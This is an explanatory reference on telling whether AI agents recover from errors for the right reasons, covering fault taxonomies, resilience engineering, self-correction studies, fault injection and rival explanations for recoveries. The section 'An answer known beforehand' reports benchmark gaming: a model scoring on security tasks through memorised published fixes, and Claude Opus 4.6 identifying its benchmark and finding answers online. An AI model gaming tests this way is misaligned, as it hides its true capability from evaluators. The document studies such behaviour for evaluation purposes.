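# Telling whether an AI agent recovers from errors for the right reasons

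## What error recovery is, and what makes a reason the right one

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may be search engines, web browsers, databases or payment systems. Agents often go wrong partway through a task and still finish it. In error recovery, the agent's own later steps remove an error or its effect on the task. Operators rely on error recovery because they cannot watch every step of a long run. But they can learn little from a finished task about how the agent completed it. The agent may have noticed the error and dealt with it, or it may have repeated the same action until the problem went away.

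*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent starts with a goal and a first observation, such as a screenshot. At each step it writes some reasoning, takes an action and receives a new observation. Its next action depends on the goal and everything recorded so far. This ordered record is called the trace. A run of T steps has the trace τ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, r_T, a_T, o_T), where r is reasoning, a is action and o is observation.

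*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the ordinary software that surrounds the model and keeps its loop running, and lists retry logic among the harness's parts. If the harness re-sends a failed call, the run can recover without the error ever reaching the model. Duan and colleagues count built-in retries as part of the agent's self-recovery, which suits their purpose, but an evaluator who wants to know why a run recovered has to separate what the model did from what the harness did.

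### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary comes from the engineering of reliable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can therefore lead to an error and then a failure, and when one component fails, its failure is a fault for whatever depends on it.

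Suppose a flight-price service stops refreshing its stored prices. This is a fault for an agent that calls the service. When the agent copies yesterday's fare of $210 into its plan, the run contains an error. If the agent then pays today's fare of $340 for a traveller whose limit is $250, the result is a failure. Recovery happens after the error and before the failure.

Errors can also disappear unnoticed. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system may overwrite a bad value before it does harm, or may never need it. For example, an agent might misread a fare, then replace the wrong value by luck when it repeats the search for an unrelated reason. Recognition therefore needs to be recorded separately from recovery. It is the point at which the agent shows, in words or by a targeted action, that it has noticed the error.

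Duan and colleagues examined 1,259 traces of agents working in browsers and desktop applications and found 1,403 errors, of which the agents recovered from 725. Recognition of the error was visible in 553 of these recoveries but not in the other 172, nearly a quarter. In one example, an agent has already established which of two products meets the requirements, but it keeps switching between their pages before eventually picking the right one. The loop ends, but no step in the trace shows a diagnosis. The agent may still have registered the problem, since a model need not write down everything that influences its actions. Even so, such cases are common enough that nobody should infer recognition from recovery alone.

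Task success is an even weaker sign. In the same data, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error in the trace and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

### Two booking agents

Two hypothetical flight-booking agents face the same 100 test tasks. In every task, the price-search tool returns "service unavailable" on the first call. Both agents recover in the 80 tasks where the outage clears within a minute and fail in the 20 where it outlasts the time limit. Any agent that kept calling would score 80%, so the score depends at least as much on how long the outages last as on the agents.

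The first agent repeats any call that does not give it a flight to book. It responds the same way to an outage, an expired login and a correct report that the route has no seats. The second agent reads the message, waits and calls again. It then checks whether the result has the right date and a recent price, and whether the fare on the payment page matches that price.

Now the tool develops a different fault and returns yesterday's prices in the usual format, with no error message. The response still shows when it was last updated, and the payment page shows the true fare. The first agent has a flight to book, so it goes ahead and overpays. The second finds the mismatch, discards the stale price and looks up the fare on the airline's own site. Although the two agents scored the same on the test, they respond differently to this fault, which the test did not include.

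### Dependence, fit and reach

The rest of this reference uses its own working definition, which is not standard in the field. An agent recovers for the right reasons when its recovery depends on evidence of the error, its response fits the actual fault, and its ability to recover extends to faults unlike those in its training. A "reason" here is whatever the corrective step causally depends on, whether or not the agent understands or experiences anything.

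A corrective step depends on the evidence of an error if the agent would not have taken it without that evidence, with everything else unchanged. The first booking agent does badly on this test because it repeats its call just as readily when the tool correctly reports a full flight. The second agent's corrections do depend on the evidence, because it runs its checks every time but corrects something only when a check finds a problem.

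Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish error handling that starts on demand, after detection, from compensation that a system applies at fixed times whether or not it has detected an error. The second kind can be good engineering, but constant masking can hide a progressive loss of spare capacity until the system fails. An agent that retries everything three times would likewise keep its operators from noticing that a service is getting worse each week.

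Fit means that the response suits the fault. Calling the tool again suits a temporary outage but doesn't fix an expired login, and a stale price requires another source. The first agent's response fit the faults in the test only because they were all outages. An agent can also satisfy dependence but lack fit, for instance by noticing the old timestamp and then calling the same broken tool ten more times.

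Reach is the hardest of the three to establish, because it concerns faults that the evaluator may not have thought of. Duan and colleagues found a hint that reach is often limited. They looked at pairs of errors in the same trace where the agent had recovered from the earlier one. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of pairs when it was the same type as the earlier one, compared with 47.5% when it was a different type. Differences in difficulty between error types may account for part of the gap.

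All three conditions admit of degrees, and an agent may meet them for outages and miss them for stale data.

### Shortcuts, and why ordinary tests miss them

The first booking agent relies on what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. In its best-known example, an image classifier labels cows correctly when they stand on grass but fails when they stand elsewhere. In another, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

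Their toy experiment shows why testing did not catch this sooner. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images laid out the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels all give the right answers on the original layout, so testing on more images from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned.

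In the booking test, outages and successful retries appear together, as cows and grass do in photographs. Testing a thousand more outages would have produced two scores near 80% again, with a smaller margin of error.

### The objection that only behaviour matters

*Position* (2026), which argues for behavioural tests of AI systems alongside performance scores, holds that for agents in complex environments, the process is often the most reliable source of information about outcomes once conditions change. This is its reply to the view that the ends justify the means, which it treats as the root of many objections to such tests. An operator might take that view and say that the agent's reasons don't matter if the bookings come out right.

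The objection does hold in one case, when the agent will face the same outages in use as in the test, in the same proportions. Then 80% is all the operator needs to know. But operators rarely know that use will match the test, and they can't learn it from the agent's past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows formally that two different internal models of the world can both be consistent with everything an observer has seen an AI system do in one domain, and still favour different decisions outside it.

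Some evidence also suggests that knowing the process improves prediction in practice. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to predict whether a language model will answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. One of its five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and an unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. On such inputs, predictions based on internal features that cause the model's answers were more reliable than predictions based on the model's confidence or on features chosen without regard to cause. The best method improved the average score for ranking right answers above wrong ones by 13.84% over earlier methods. The tasks were short questions without tool use or error recovery, so the result supports the general principle but doesn't show whether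 it applies to agents.

Reasons matter here because evaluators can use them to predict how an agent will behave outside the test. An evaluator who could observe the agent under every fault it will ever meet would not need to know its reasons.

### Can models correct themselves?

A few years ago, it was seriously doubtful whether language models could notice their own errors at all. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model reviews and revises its answer with no outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier papers had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Huang, Chen and colleagues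 concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and a "wait" in that chain is poor evidence by itself that the model has recognised an error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, led a model to reflect on its work and try alternatives. The model's use of "wait" rose suddenly at one stage in training, which the paper presented as an "aha moment". But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found such phrases in the model before reinforcement learning, and found that after training they did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) analysed more than a million traces from small models and detected a change of strategy in about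 6.31% of them, usually alongside lower accuracy.

Better evidence comes from tests that plant a known error. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Fourteen models without reasoning training had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning their accuracy was 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the mistake appeared to be their own. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui traces part of the difference to training data that contains errors followed by corrections, and a small amount of such data cut the blind spot of one model without reasoning training by 76.0%. Models have also become better at finding errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 located the first mistake in worked arithmetic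 in 91.0% of cases, against 44.0% for GPT-4.

By 2026, the unqualified 2023 claim that models cannot correct themselves without help no longer holds. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found gains from unaided revision across five newer models. The gains were largest on logic problems where a model can easily check a proposed answer. On those problems, a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average. The strongest model gained least on the harder reasoning tasks, possibly because it already corrects itself while reasoning.

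Revision still does damage, however. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 openly available models and found that a second look lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 tested on yes-or-no reading questions. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If A is the share of answers that are right at first, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate,

where the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose the recovery rate is 40% and the harm rate 3%. A model that starts at 50% gains 18.5 points, while one that starts at 95% loses almost a point, because it has so few errors left to repair. A recovery rate quoted alone can therefore flatter an agent that disturbs sound work.

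Unlike the models in most of these studies, agents keep receiving outside evidence from their tools. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts an observation as external only if it originates outside the inference that produced the answer, so a critique from a second model looking at the same record does not qualify. The "service unavailable" message qualifies, and the booking agent receives it without having to look for it. To find out that prices are stale, the agent has to read the timestamp or open the payment page. If an evaluator's system flags stale prices and the live system will not, the test measures recovery with help that the agent won't have in live use.

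## Choosing the claim to test, with help from resilience engineering

"The agent recovers from errors" is too vague a claim to test. It could mean that the agent gets back to its task after an outage, handles every fault on a list, or will handle problems nobody thought to list. An evaluator who doesn't choose between these meanings at the start may test one and report the result as evidence for another.

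Resilience engineering, the study of how complex systems cope with surprise, has terms that help in choosing which claim to test. Its researchers have mostly studied people and the machines they operate, in hospitals, cockpits, space mission control and large websites. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (Hollnagel, 2009) describes a resilient system as one that can adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance and so keep performing as required. Reach, the ability to recover from faults unlike those in training, is a version of the same idea for a single agent.

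### Four meanings of resilience

Specialists use "resilience" to mean different things. *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts these uses into rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Each concept leads to a different claim about an agent, and each claim needs a different test. In some of these tests, the evaluator plants errors, called injected faults, and compares the results with clean runs, in which the same agent does the same task without an injected fault.

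| Meaning | Claim about an agent | Test the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | After an error, the agent returns to acceptable progress. | Find or cause errors, then measure how often the agent gets back on course and at what cost. |
| Robustness | The agent keeps up its performance under a stated set of faults. | Inject every fault in the set, at stated severities, and compare with clean runs. |
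| Graceful extensibility | When a surprise takes the agent past its usual limits, it stretches its performance by changing how it works. | Use faults that differ in a stated way from those in its training and tuning, and continue past the point where its usual responses fail. |
| Sustained adaptability | The agent, with the people and software around it, stays able to adapt as tools and tasks change. | Follow the whole arrangement through months of real changes, repeating the other tests along the way. |

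Rebound is the easiest of these to measure, but a badly built score can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a catalogue of agent metrics, lists "multi-step task resilience", which is the number of tasks with a successful self-recovery divided by the total number of multi-step tasks. Despite its name, this metric measures only rebound, and the total includes tasks in which nothing went wrong. An agent that makes an error in half its tasks and recovers every time scores 50%, while an agent that makes no errors scores zero. Dividing by the number of tasks that contain an error would fix this.

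A high score on listed faults is evidence of robustness only to those faults. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), agents recovered from about 81% of faults that were explicit (they came with an error message) and transient (they could clear on a retry). Recovery fell below 20% for faults that were silent (the tool returned plausible but wrong data) and persistent (a retry could not clear them). Scores on clean tasks cannot replace tests with faults either. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found two models with the same score on clean tasks, one of which lost almost three times as much as the other under disturbance.

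A system can also be robust without recognizing an error. Suppose the harness requests a fare from three services and passes on the middle value. One wildly wrong fare then does no harm, although neither the harness nor the model has detected it.

Graceful extensibility requires more. Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* gives the example of an emergency department after a mass-casualty event, which has to draw on new resources and change its priorities and ways of working. Similarly, a booking agent that finds every price source stale might hold a refundable fare or ask the traveller instead of searching again.

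Sustained adaptability is a property of a network more than of any one member. A claim that an agent has it would have to cover the agent's operators, its harness and successive versions of its model, and a one-off evaluation cannot support such a claim.

### Boundaries, brittleness and saturation

Every system can handle only a limited range of disturbances, because its resources are finite and its surroundings vary. Woods calls the zone at the edge of that range, where the system's performance changes character, the "boundary". It can be sharp or blurred, and it moves as conditions change. A system is brittle if its performance falls rapidly or collapses when events push it past the boundary. Woods says systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise.

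Suppose an evaluator tests two agents at five levels of disturbance severity. As severity increases, the first agent's success rate falls by ten points per level, from 90% to 50%. The second agent's stays at 85% for four levels, then drops to 10% at the fifth. Both agents average 70%. If the evaluator stops at level four, the averages become 75% and 85%, and the brittle second agent looks better by ten points. An evaluator who claims that an agent is robust should therefore state the highest severity tested and report the score at each level.

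Woods argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that as systems grow in scale and interdependence, their average performance improves, but large collapses make up a greater share of their failures. A newer version of an agent might likewise score higher overall and still have a point past which its performance collapses.

Saturation occurs when a system uses up all its resources responding to current demands. An agent's resources are easy to count: tool calls, time, money and the amount of text the model can take in at once. If an agent is allowed 40 calls and uses 36 of them to recover from an outage, it gets the same success score as an agent that used four, but it has almost none left for the next fault. Recording the remaining budget after each recovery takes little effort and shows how close the agent came to its limit.

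A gradual decline in performance is not enough to establish graceful extensibility, because an agent can also decline gradually while repeating a routine that succeeds less and less often. The evaluator has to read the trace to see whether the agent changed how it works.

### Three patterns of breakdown

*Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by Woods and Branlat, describes three general patterns of failure, using cases from urban firefighting and crisis management. Each pattern has a counterpart in agents, and tests that inject one fault per run can easily miss all three.

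Decompensation happens when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. The system may look fine from outside until late in the process. For example, an AI agent booking a trip might find the search tool slow on the first leg and keep retrying until it succeeds. Each attempt takes time and adds another error message to the text the agent must read. By the third leg, the agent has run out of both time and room for more text, and the booking fails. An evaluator can test for this by placing several faults in one run and comparing the result with runs that contain each fault alone.

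Parts of a system work at cross-purposes when each adapts sensibly to its own situation but the combined result harms the whole. Suppose one agent books flights and another books hotels for the same trip. The flight agent finds Tuesday full and moves the traveller to Wednesday. The hotel agent finds its first choice full and books a non-refundable room elsewhere for Tuesday night. Both traces show a successful recovery, but the traveller has paid for a room that will sit empty, so the evaluator needs to score the trip as well as the agents.

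A system gets stuck in outdated approaches when it relies too heavily on what worked before. Woods cites the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, before which the organisation, under pressure to keep up production, discounted signs that the system was operating well outside its boundaries. The booking agent that repeats every failed call has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Retrying gets it through short outages, but it keeps retrying when the login expires. An evaluator can let one response succeed several times, change the fault so that that response no longer works, and count the steps before the agent tries something else. The count is evidence about the agent's reasons, because an agent that retries based on evidence of an outage should stop when that evidence changes.

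### Anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning

Hollnagel names anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning as the four abilities behind resilient performance. In a panel discussion in Communications of the ACM, John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described them as knowing what to expect, what to look for, what to do and what just happened.

Recovery scores mostly measure responding, but the trace also contains signs of anticipating, monitoring and learning. A booking agent anticipates trouble if it notes a second flight before trying to pay for the first. It monitors if it checks when a service last updated its prices. If the outbound fare proves stale and the agent avoids the same service for the return flight, it has learned something within the run. Learning from one run to the next usually requires stored memory, since an agent's underlying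 model does not normally change while in use.

Good anticipation can make an agent look worse. If the agent checks the fare against the airline's site before putting it in the plan, the error never occurs and there is no recovery to count. Evaluators should record the errors an agent avoided as well as those it repaired.

### Applying the ideas to AI agents

In a December 2025 talk, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) returned to a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the actual world, so an action that is right according to the model may do harm in practice. An agent that pays for a ticket based on yesterday's fare is a small example. Woods expects the harm to grow as people delegate more authority to more capable agents. He also thinks AI developers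 overestimate the competence of their algorithms and underestimate the anomalies and surprises of real use.

One of his remedies is a test of joint activity, in which the evaluator disrupts work that several people and agents are doing together, then observes how well they coordinate and whether they can resume while effects of the disruption linger. He also wants agents to adapt before they reach saturation.

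Part of his evidence is a 2025 re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues, who found that automated systems could hide the misbehaviour of other automated systems. Automation that compensated for such misbehaviour could also put an aircraft into unusual states that were even harder for the crew to recover from. This gives evaluators a reason to check whether an agent tells its operator about the faults it has worked around, although the study covered flight automation and did not measure how AI agents behave.

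*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tries to measure Woods's concepts. It tested ten agent designs on 400 household tasks in a simulator, with disturbances to objects, instructions and physical conditions. It measured rebound, graceful extensibility, and a form of robustness that it calls stability. It left out sustained adaptability because that is harder to observe within a run.

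Its measure of rebound is recovery cost, which is the extra planning, movement and risk between the step where a run leaves its normal course and the step where it returns, scaled by how much of the task remained. Two designs, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed almost the same share of tasks (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times CoPAL's (57.3 versus 11.9). This is good evidence that similar success rates can hide very different processes, but a low recovery cost does not show that an agent recovered for the right reasons. An agent that retries blindly and succeeds at once can have a lower recovery cost than one that checks carefully. The design with the lowest recovery cost, ReAct, completed only 38.5% of tasks.

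For graceful extensibility, the researchers raised the severity of stress, λ, from 0 to 1 and computed a margin M(λ). The margin compares progress, recovery cost, stability and safety with minimum standards and averages the worst of those comparisons, so that zero means barely acceptable. An agent's stress capacity is then

λ* = the highest λ at which M(λ) ≥ 0.

CoPAL reached a stress capacity (λ*) of 0.85, while AgentEvolver reached only 0.21 despite completing 48.8% of tasks. λ* is useful for locating a boundary, but it doesn't measure what happens beyond it. Two agents with the same λ* could differ there, with one declining gradually and the other collapsing. The researchers also set the scale in advance, so in Woods's terms stress capacity is closer to robustness than to graceful extensibility, which concerns surprise.

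In the same work, a change intended to improve performance under high stress raised completion from 0.833 to 0.917 but also raised recovery cost from 36.70 to 99.59. This is a reason to keep the claims separate, since a single resilience score would hide the trade-off.

### Breaking live systems on purpose

Software companies injected faults into their own live services long before anyone did this to language-model agents. Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, designed an exercise called GameDay at Amazon in the early 2000s. He told the panel in Communications of the ACM that staff knew months ahead that an exercise was coming, but not exactly when or which data centre would go down. His team then switched off the power to a real facility and let people respond. Google's version ran for three or four days and included deliberately corrupted data.

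*The Antifragile Organization*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes how Netflix automated the practice. Its Chaos Monkey program shut down randomly chosen virtual servers while they were serving customers. Once engineers had made these shutdowns harmless, they faced the harder problem of servers that were unhealthy but still responding. They built Latency Monkey to imitate such servers by adding artificial delays. Silent faults are similarly harder for agents to handle than explicit ones.

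Engineers now call this approach chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied it to language-model agents, using adjustable sets of faults that imitate failures in live use, and describes itself as the first systematic attempt to do so. According to the Netflix account, inducing failures that the designers planned for confirms that a system behaves as intended, but nobody can induce every possible failure.

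### Objections to the borrowing

Woods's evidence comes largely from organisations of people, and he has called the ability to catch trouble outside the plan "a fundamentally human capability". A hospital can call in off-duty staff, for example, while an agent cannot give itself more tool calls. But in a lecture abstract for the IEEE Control Systems Society, Woods argues that all adaptive systems, including biological and cognitive ones, need graceful extensibility because all have limits and all meet surprises. If he is right, agents need it too, but they may not have it, and they may not get it the way a hospital does. Researchers can apply the definitions and test designs to agents, but findings about hospitals cannot replace results on agents.

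A harder objection is that nobody can list surprises in advance. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, make the case for mobile phone networks. Lists of threats are unlikely to cover events that designers could not foresee, and artificial training data has the same gap. Training adds a further difficulty, because most machine-learning systems learn by minimising average loss. An event with probability ε contributes roughly

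ε × the average loss when the event happens,

which shrinks to nothing as ε does. If a fault strikes one booking in a million and costs $10,000, it adds one cent to the average cost of a booking. Training on that average gives a system almost no incentive to prepare for the fault.

The argument holds for specific preparation, but a general habit may be useful enough on ordinary days to justify itself. An agent might learn to check fares against the payment page because small discrepancies are common, and the same check could then catch a fault that had never occurred before. Similarly, according to Woods, shuttle mission controllers practised handling anomalies while expecting the next one to differ from all those they had rehearsed. We need to test whether an agent's habits carry over in this way.

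Woods also distinguishes surprise from rarity. An event is surprising when it doesn't fit the system's model of the world, however often it happens elsewhere. This helps answer the complaint that a planned test is never a complete surprise, because the agent may never have met anything like the fault the evaluator chose.

Planned tests can also surprise the evaluator. According to the account in Communications of the ACM, GameDay exercises typically start from a script but often depart from it. Google once shut down a facility and discovered that the system for paging its engineers was inside. On another occasion, taking down a network in São Paulo broke links in Mexico through a dependency nobody had known about. Such surprises are less likely when agents are tested in a simulator, because a mock airline website, for example, has few dependencies beyond those its builders put in.

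### Writing the claim down

No test can support the claim that an agent handles surprises in general. An evaluator can claim graceful extensibility only for specified kinds of unfamiliar fault, and many operators need less. If an agent works with a few stable tools whose faults are on record, robustness to those faults may be enough. If it spends money through services that change every month, the operator also needs evidence of how it handles unfamiliar faults.

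A usable claim specifies the limits on the agent's resources, the fault and its severity, the required performance, and the evidence the correction should depend on. For the booking agent, the claim might be: "When one price source returns fares up to a day old, the agent completes at least 90% of bookings within the traveller's limit, using at most 40 tool calls and ten minutes per booking. It rejects a fare as stale only when the update time or the payment page shows that it is." An evaluator could test the first sentence by injecting stale fares and counting the completed bookings. To test the second, the evaluator also needs to compare what the agent does when only the update time or the payment page changes. Neither test covers expired logins or two stale sources at once.

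## Reading the traces and listing rival explanations

Before planting any faults, an evaluator can learn a lot from the agent's existing traces. Agents make many errors on their own, and reading about them takes little effort. But a trace doesn't show what the agent would have done if the evidence had been different, so reading traces can rule out some explanations of a recovery but rarely leaves just one.

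### Marking up a trace

Duan and colleagues' ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 traces, offers a workable method. For each error, annotators mark the step where it first appears, the step where the agent first shows recognition, and the step where recovery is complete. They also write a recovery criterion, an observable state that would establish that the error or the obstacle it created is gone. The written criterion keeps them from counting an error as fixed just because the agent says it is. In one trace, an agent searching for flights on Delta's website selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" there at step 4. It recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens Delta's site at step 8 to resume the search.

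Two language models annotated each trace separately, and three researchers then checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trace and resolved the disagreement by discussion. They could see the models' labels, which may have influenced their judgments, so it would be safer for at least one person to annotate a sample without seeing those labels.

The evaluator should also read stretches where nothing went wrong. The careful booking agent from the earlier example checks every fare against the payment page, so a check that follows an error is not necessarily a response to it. Failed runs are also useful because they can show whether the agent reacts the same way even when the reaction doesn't suit the problem. If it does, its successes are weaker evidence about its reasons.

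### What ReInBench found

In 986 of the 1,259 traces, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 attempted desktop and browser tasks from a test suite called OSWorld. In the other 273, an agent using GPT-5 attempted web tasks. Newer models outperform all four, so the rates describe an older generation of models.

Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in the OSWorld tasks and 66 of 201 (32.8%) in the web tasks. The web traces had no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries.

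The median recovery took two steps in OSWorld and three on the web, although the slowest took 78. Agents typically recognized an error about one step after it occurred, but the time from recognition to correction varied more. These intervals cover only errors from which the agent recovered, so they don't show how quickly agents notice errors in general.

The 172 recoveries without visible recognition are the most open to rival explanations. Some may be silent bypass, in which a model reaches the right result without using or mentioning an error in its reasoning. The other 553 also need scrutiny, because the annotators accepted either an explicit acknowledgment or a targeted correction as recognition, and a trained habit can look like a targeted correction.

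Newer models recovered from a larger share of their errors. On tasks where all three OSWorld models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%, so easier tasks do not explain the gain. But the models rarely succeeded on the same tasks. Among tasks where at least one model recovered from all its errors, all three did so in 7.8%, and exactly one did in 52.9%. With about one trace per model and task, this could reflect different skills or chance. Running each task several times would help to tell which.

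### Does one recovery help with the next?

Agents that had recovered from one error did better on later errors of the same type (76.0% of 200 pairs) than on those of a different type (47.5% of 413 pairs). Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery.

This is a correlation, because nobody varied whether the first recovery took place. Differences in difficulty could produce the whole gap. Suppose there are two equally common types of error, and agents recover from 80% of the easy type and 20% of the hard type without ever learning anything. Choosing pairs in which the agent recovered from the earlier error means that the earlier error is easy 80% of the time. The later error is then also easy in 80% of same-type pairs, but in only 20% of different-type pairs. The expected recovery rates for the later error are

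same type: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%,

different type: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%.

The gap is 36 points, larger than the 28.5 points in ReInBench. If the two recovery rates were 70% and 40%, the gap would shrink to about 8 points, so its size depends on how widely difficulty varies.

How easily an agent can recover from an error could vary for several reasons. Text in the wrong field is visible in the next screenshot, while a wrong file path may not cause trouble until the agent opens the file much later. An error near the end of a run leaves fewer steps in which to recover. Only some applications have an undo button. The counting method could also magnify such differences, because it pairs each recovered error with every later one. For example, an agent that makes and fixes the same trivial slip five times contributes ten same-type pairs.

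Another result from the same work fits the difficulty explanation. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that saw only the task, which model was running, and up to five steps ending at the error. Its score, averaged across recoveries and non-recoveries, was 73% to 74%, where 100% is perfect. Some of what decides a recovery is therefore already present when the error occurs. Learning may still contribute, and an evaluator could test this by planting the same later error in runs with and without the earlier one.

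### Repairs that show which evidence the agent used

Some traces show more than whether the agent noticed an error. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) imitated memory faults by flipping two bits in a single randomly chosen weight, one of the billions of numbers that make up a model. The weight stayed damaged for the whole run, so the agent had to repair its mistakes with the same faulty model that had made them. The study covers 6,814 runs, including more than 2,400 without a fault.

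The researchers analysed recovery on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents call tools over several turns. One common error was a malformed tool call, which the tool could not accept. Qwen3.6-27B still completed the task in 24.4% of its runs that contained this error, Qwen3.8-27B in 25.9% and Granite4.1-30B in 3.3%.

Rubey and colleagues identified two ways the agent corrected its errors. In some runs, it saw that the change it intended had not happened and issued a corrected call. In others, it compared its call with the tool's schema (the description of the inputs the tool accepts), found the mismatch and rewrote the call. Both explanations link the correction to particular evidence, which a recovery rate alone does not. A later test could vary that evidence, for example by changing whether the agent can see the schema.

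The other common error was a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token or fragment of text until it reaches its output limit. No agent recovered from one. Fault injection raised output by 38.0% across the three test suites, but runs with token storms accounted for 96.0% of the increase, so the 38.0% is a poor measure of how much extra output successful recovery takes.

Other faults made the content wrong, for example by causing the agent to misread a number, but its writing stayed fluent and its calls stayed valid. An evaluator who searches the traces only for error messages will miss these cases.

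The rest of this section takes the rival explanations one at a time. More than one can be true of the same recovery.

### A lucky retry

An agent that repeats a failed call may succeed because the service came back. If each attempt independently has a probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 40% and four attempts, this is about 87%, and the agent needs no diagnosis to achieve it.

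The evaluator should compare the failed call with the successful one. If they are identical, either the service must have changed or the call was unreliable. Retrying may still have been a sound response, so the evaluator should also check how the agent responds to errors that a retry cannot fix, such as an expired login. Ordinary traces often contain such errors, but if they don't, the evaluator will have to create them.

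### An error that never mattered

Agents in ReInBench completed about a fifth of the tasks in which they recovered from none of their errors, and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some. In these successful runs, either the uncorrected errors didn't affect the outcome or the grader didn't detect them.

To see whether an error mattered, the evaluator can follow the wrong value forward through the trace. A misread fare for a flight that the agent had already rejected cannot affect the booking. In less obvious cases, the evaluator can restart the run several times from just before the correction and prevent the agent from fixing the error. If these runs succeed as often as runs with the correction, the correction did not contribute to success. The agent may still have been responding to evidence when it made the correction, so it can get credit for recognising the error even though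 the correction did not save the task.

### An answer known beforehand

An agent can appear to work around a broken tool when it already has the answer from its training data. Endor Labs, a software-security company, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks based on known security flaws. It confirmed cheating on 38 of them, almost entirely because the model had memorised the maintainers' published fixes. According to Endor Labs, no prompt instruction can prevent this.

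The answer can also leak to the agent during the run. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the real setting the test imitates. Its reviewers confirmed each case they reported but warned that their method could have missed others. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case where Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was being tested on and then found the answers online.

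The warning sign in a trace is a correct value that appears before any observation containing it. Suppose a mock airline site has always charged $340 for a certain flight. The price tool returns a stale $210, and the agent writes $340 without opening the payment page. The evaluator can change the true fare to $365 and run the task again. The agent will report $365 if it reads the page and $340 if it relies on memory. An agent may also invent a plausible value after a tool fails, so a figure that matches no source is also a warning sign.

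### A routine set off by a familiar message

An agent may have learned to pause and call again after seeing "service unavailable". This differs from a lucky retry because the response depends on something in the run, and an experienced engineer might do the same. But the agent may be responding only to the words, not to the outage, in which case it might not recover when another service reports the same problem differently.

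An evaluator can separate these possibilities with two tests. The first keeps the outage but replaces the message with an unfamiliar one, such as "our systems are resting, please come back shortly". The second keeps the familiar phrase but adds that the service has closed for good. An agent that follows the meaning will wait in the first test and look for another source in the second, while an agent that follows the phrase will do worse in both.

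Natural variation in the traces can give an early indication, because error messages differ in wording between tools. The same-type result in ReInBench does not help here, because an agent with a fixed routine for each familiar error would also recover well from repeated errors of the same type and less well from others.

### Help from the harness or the prompt

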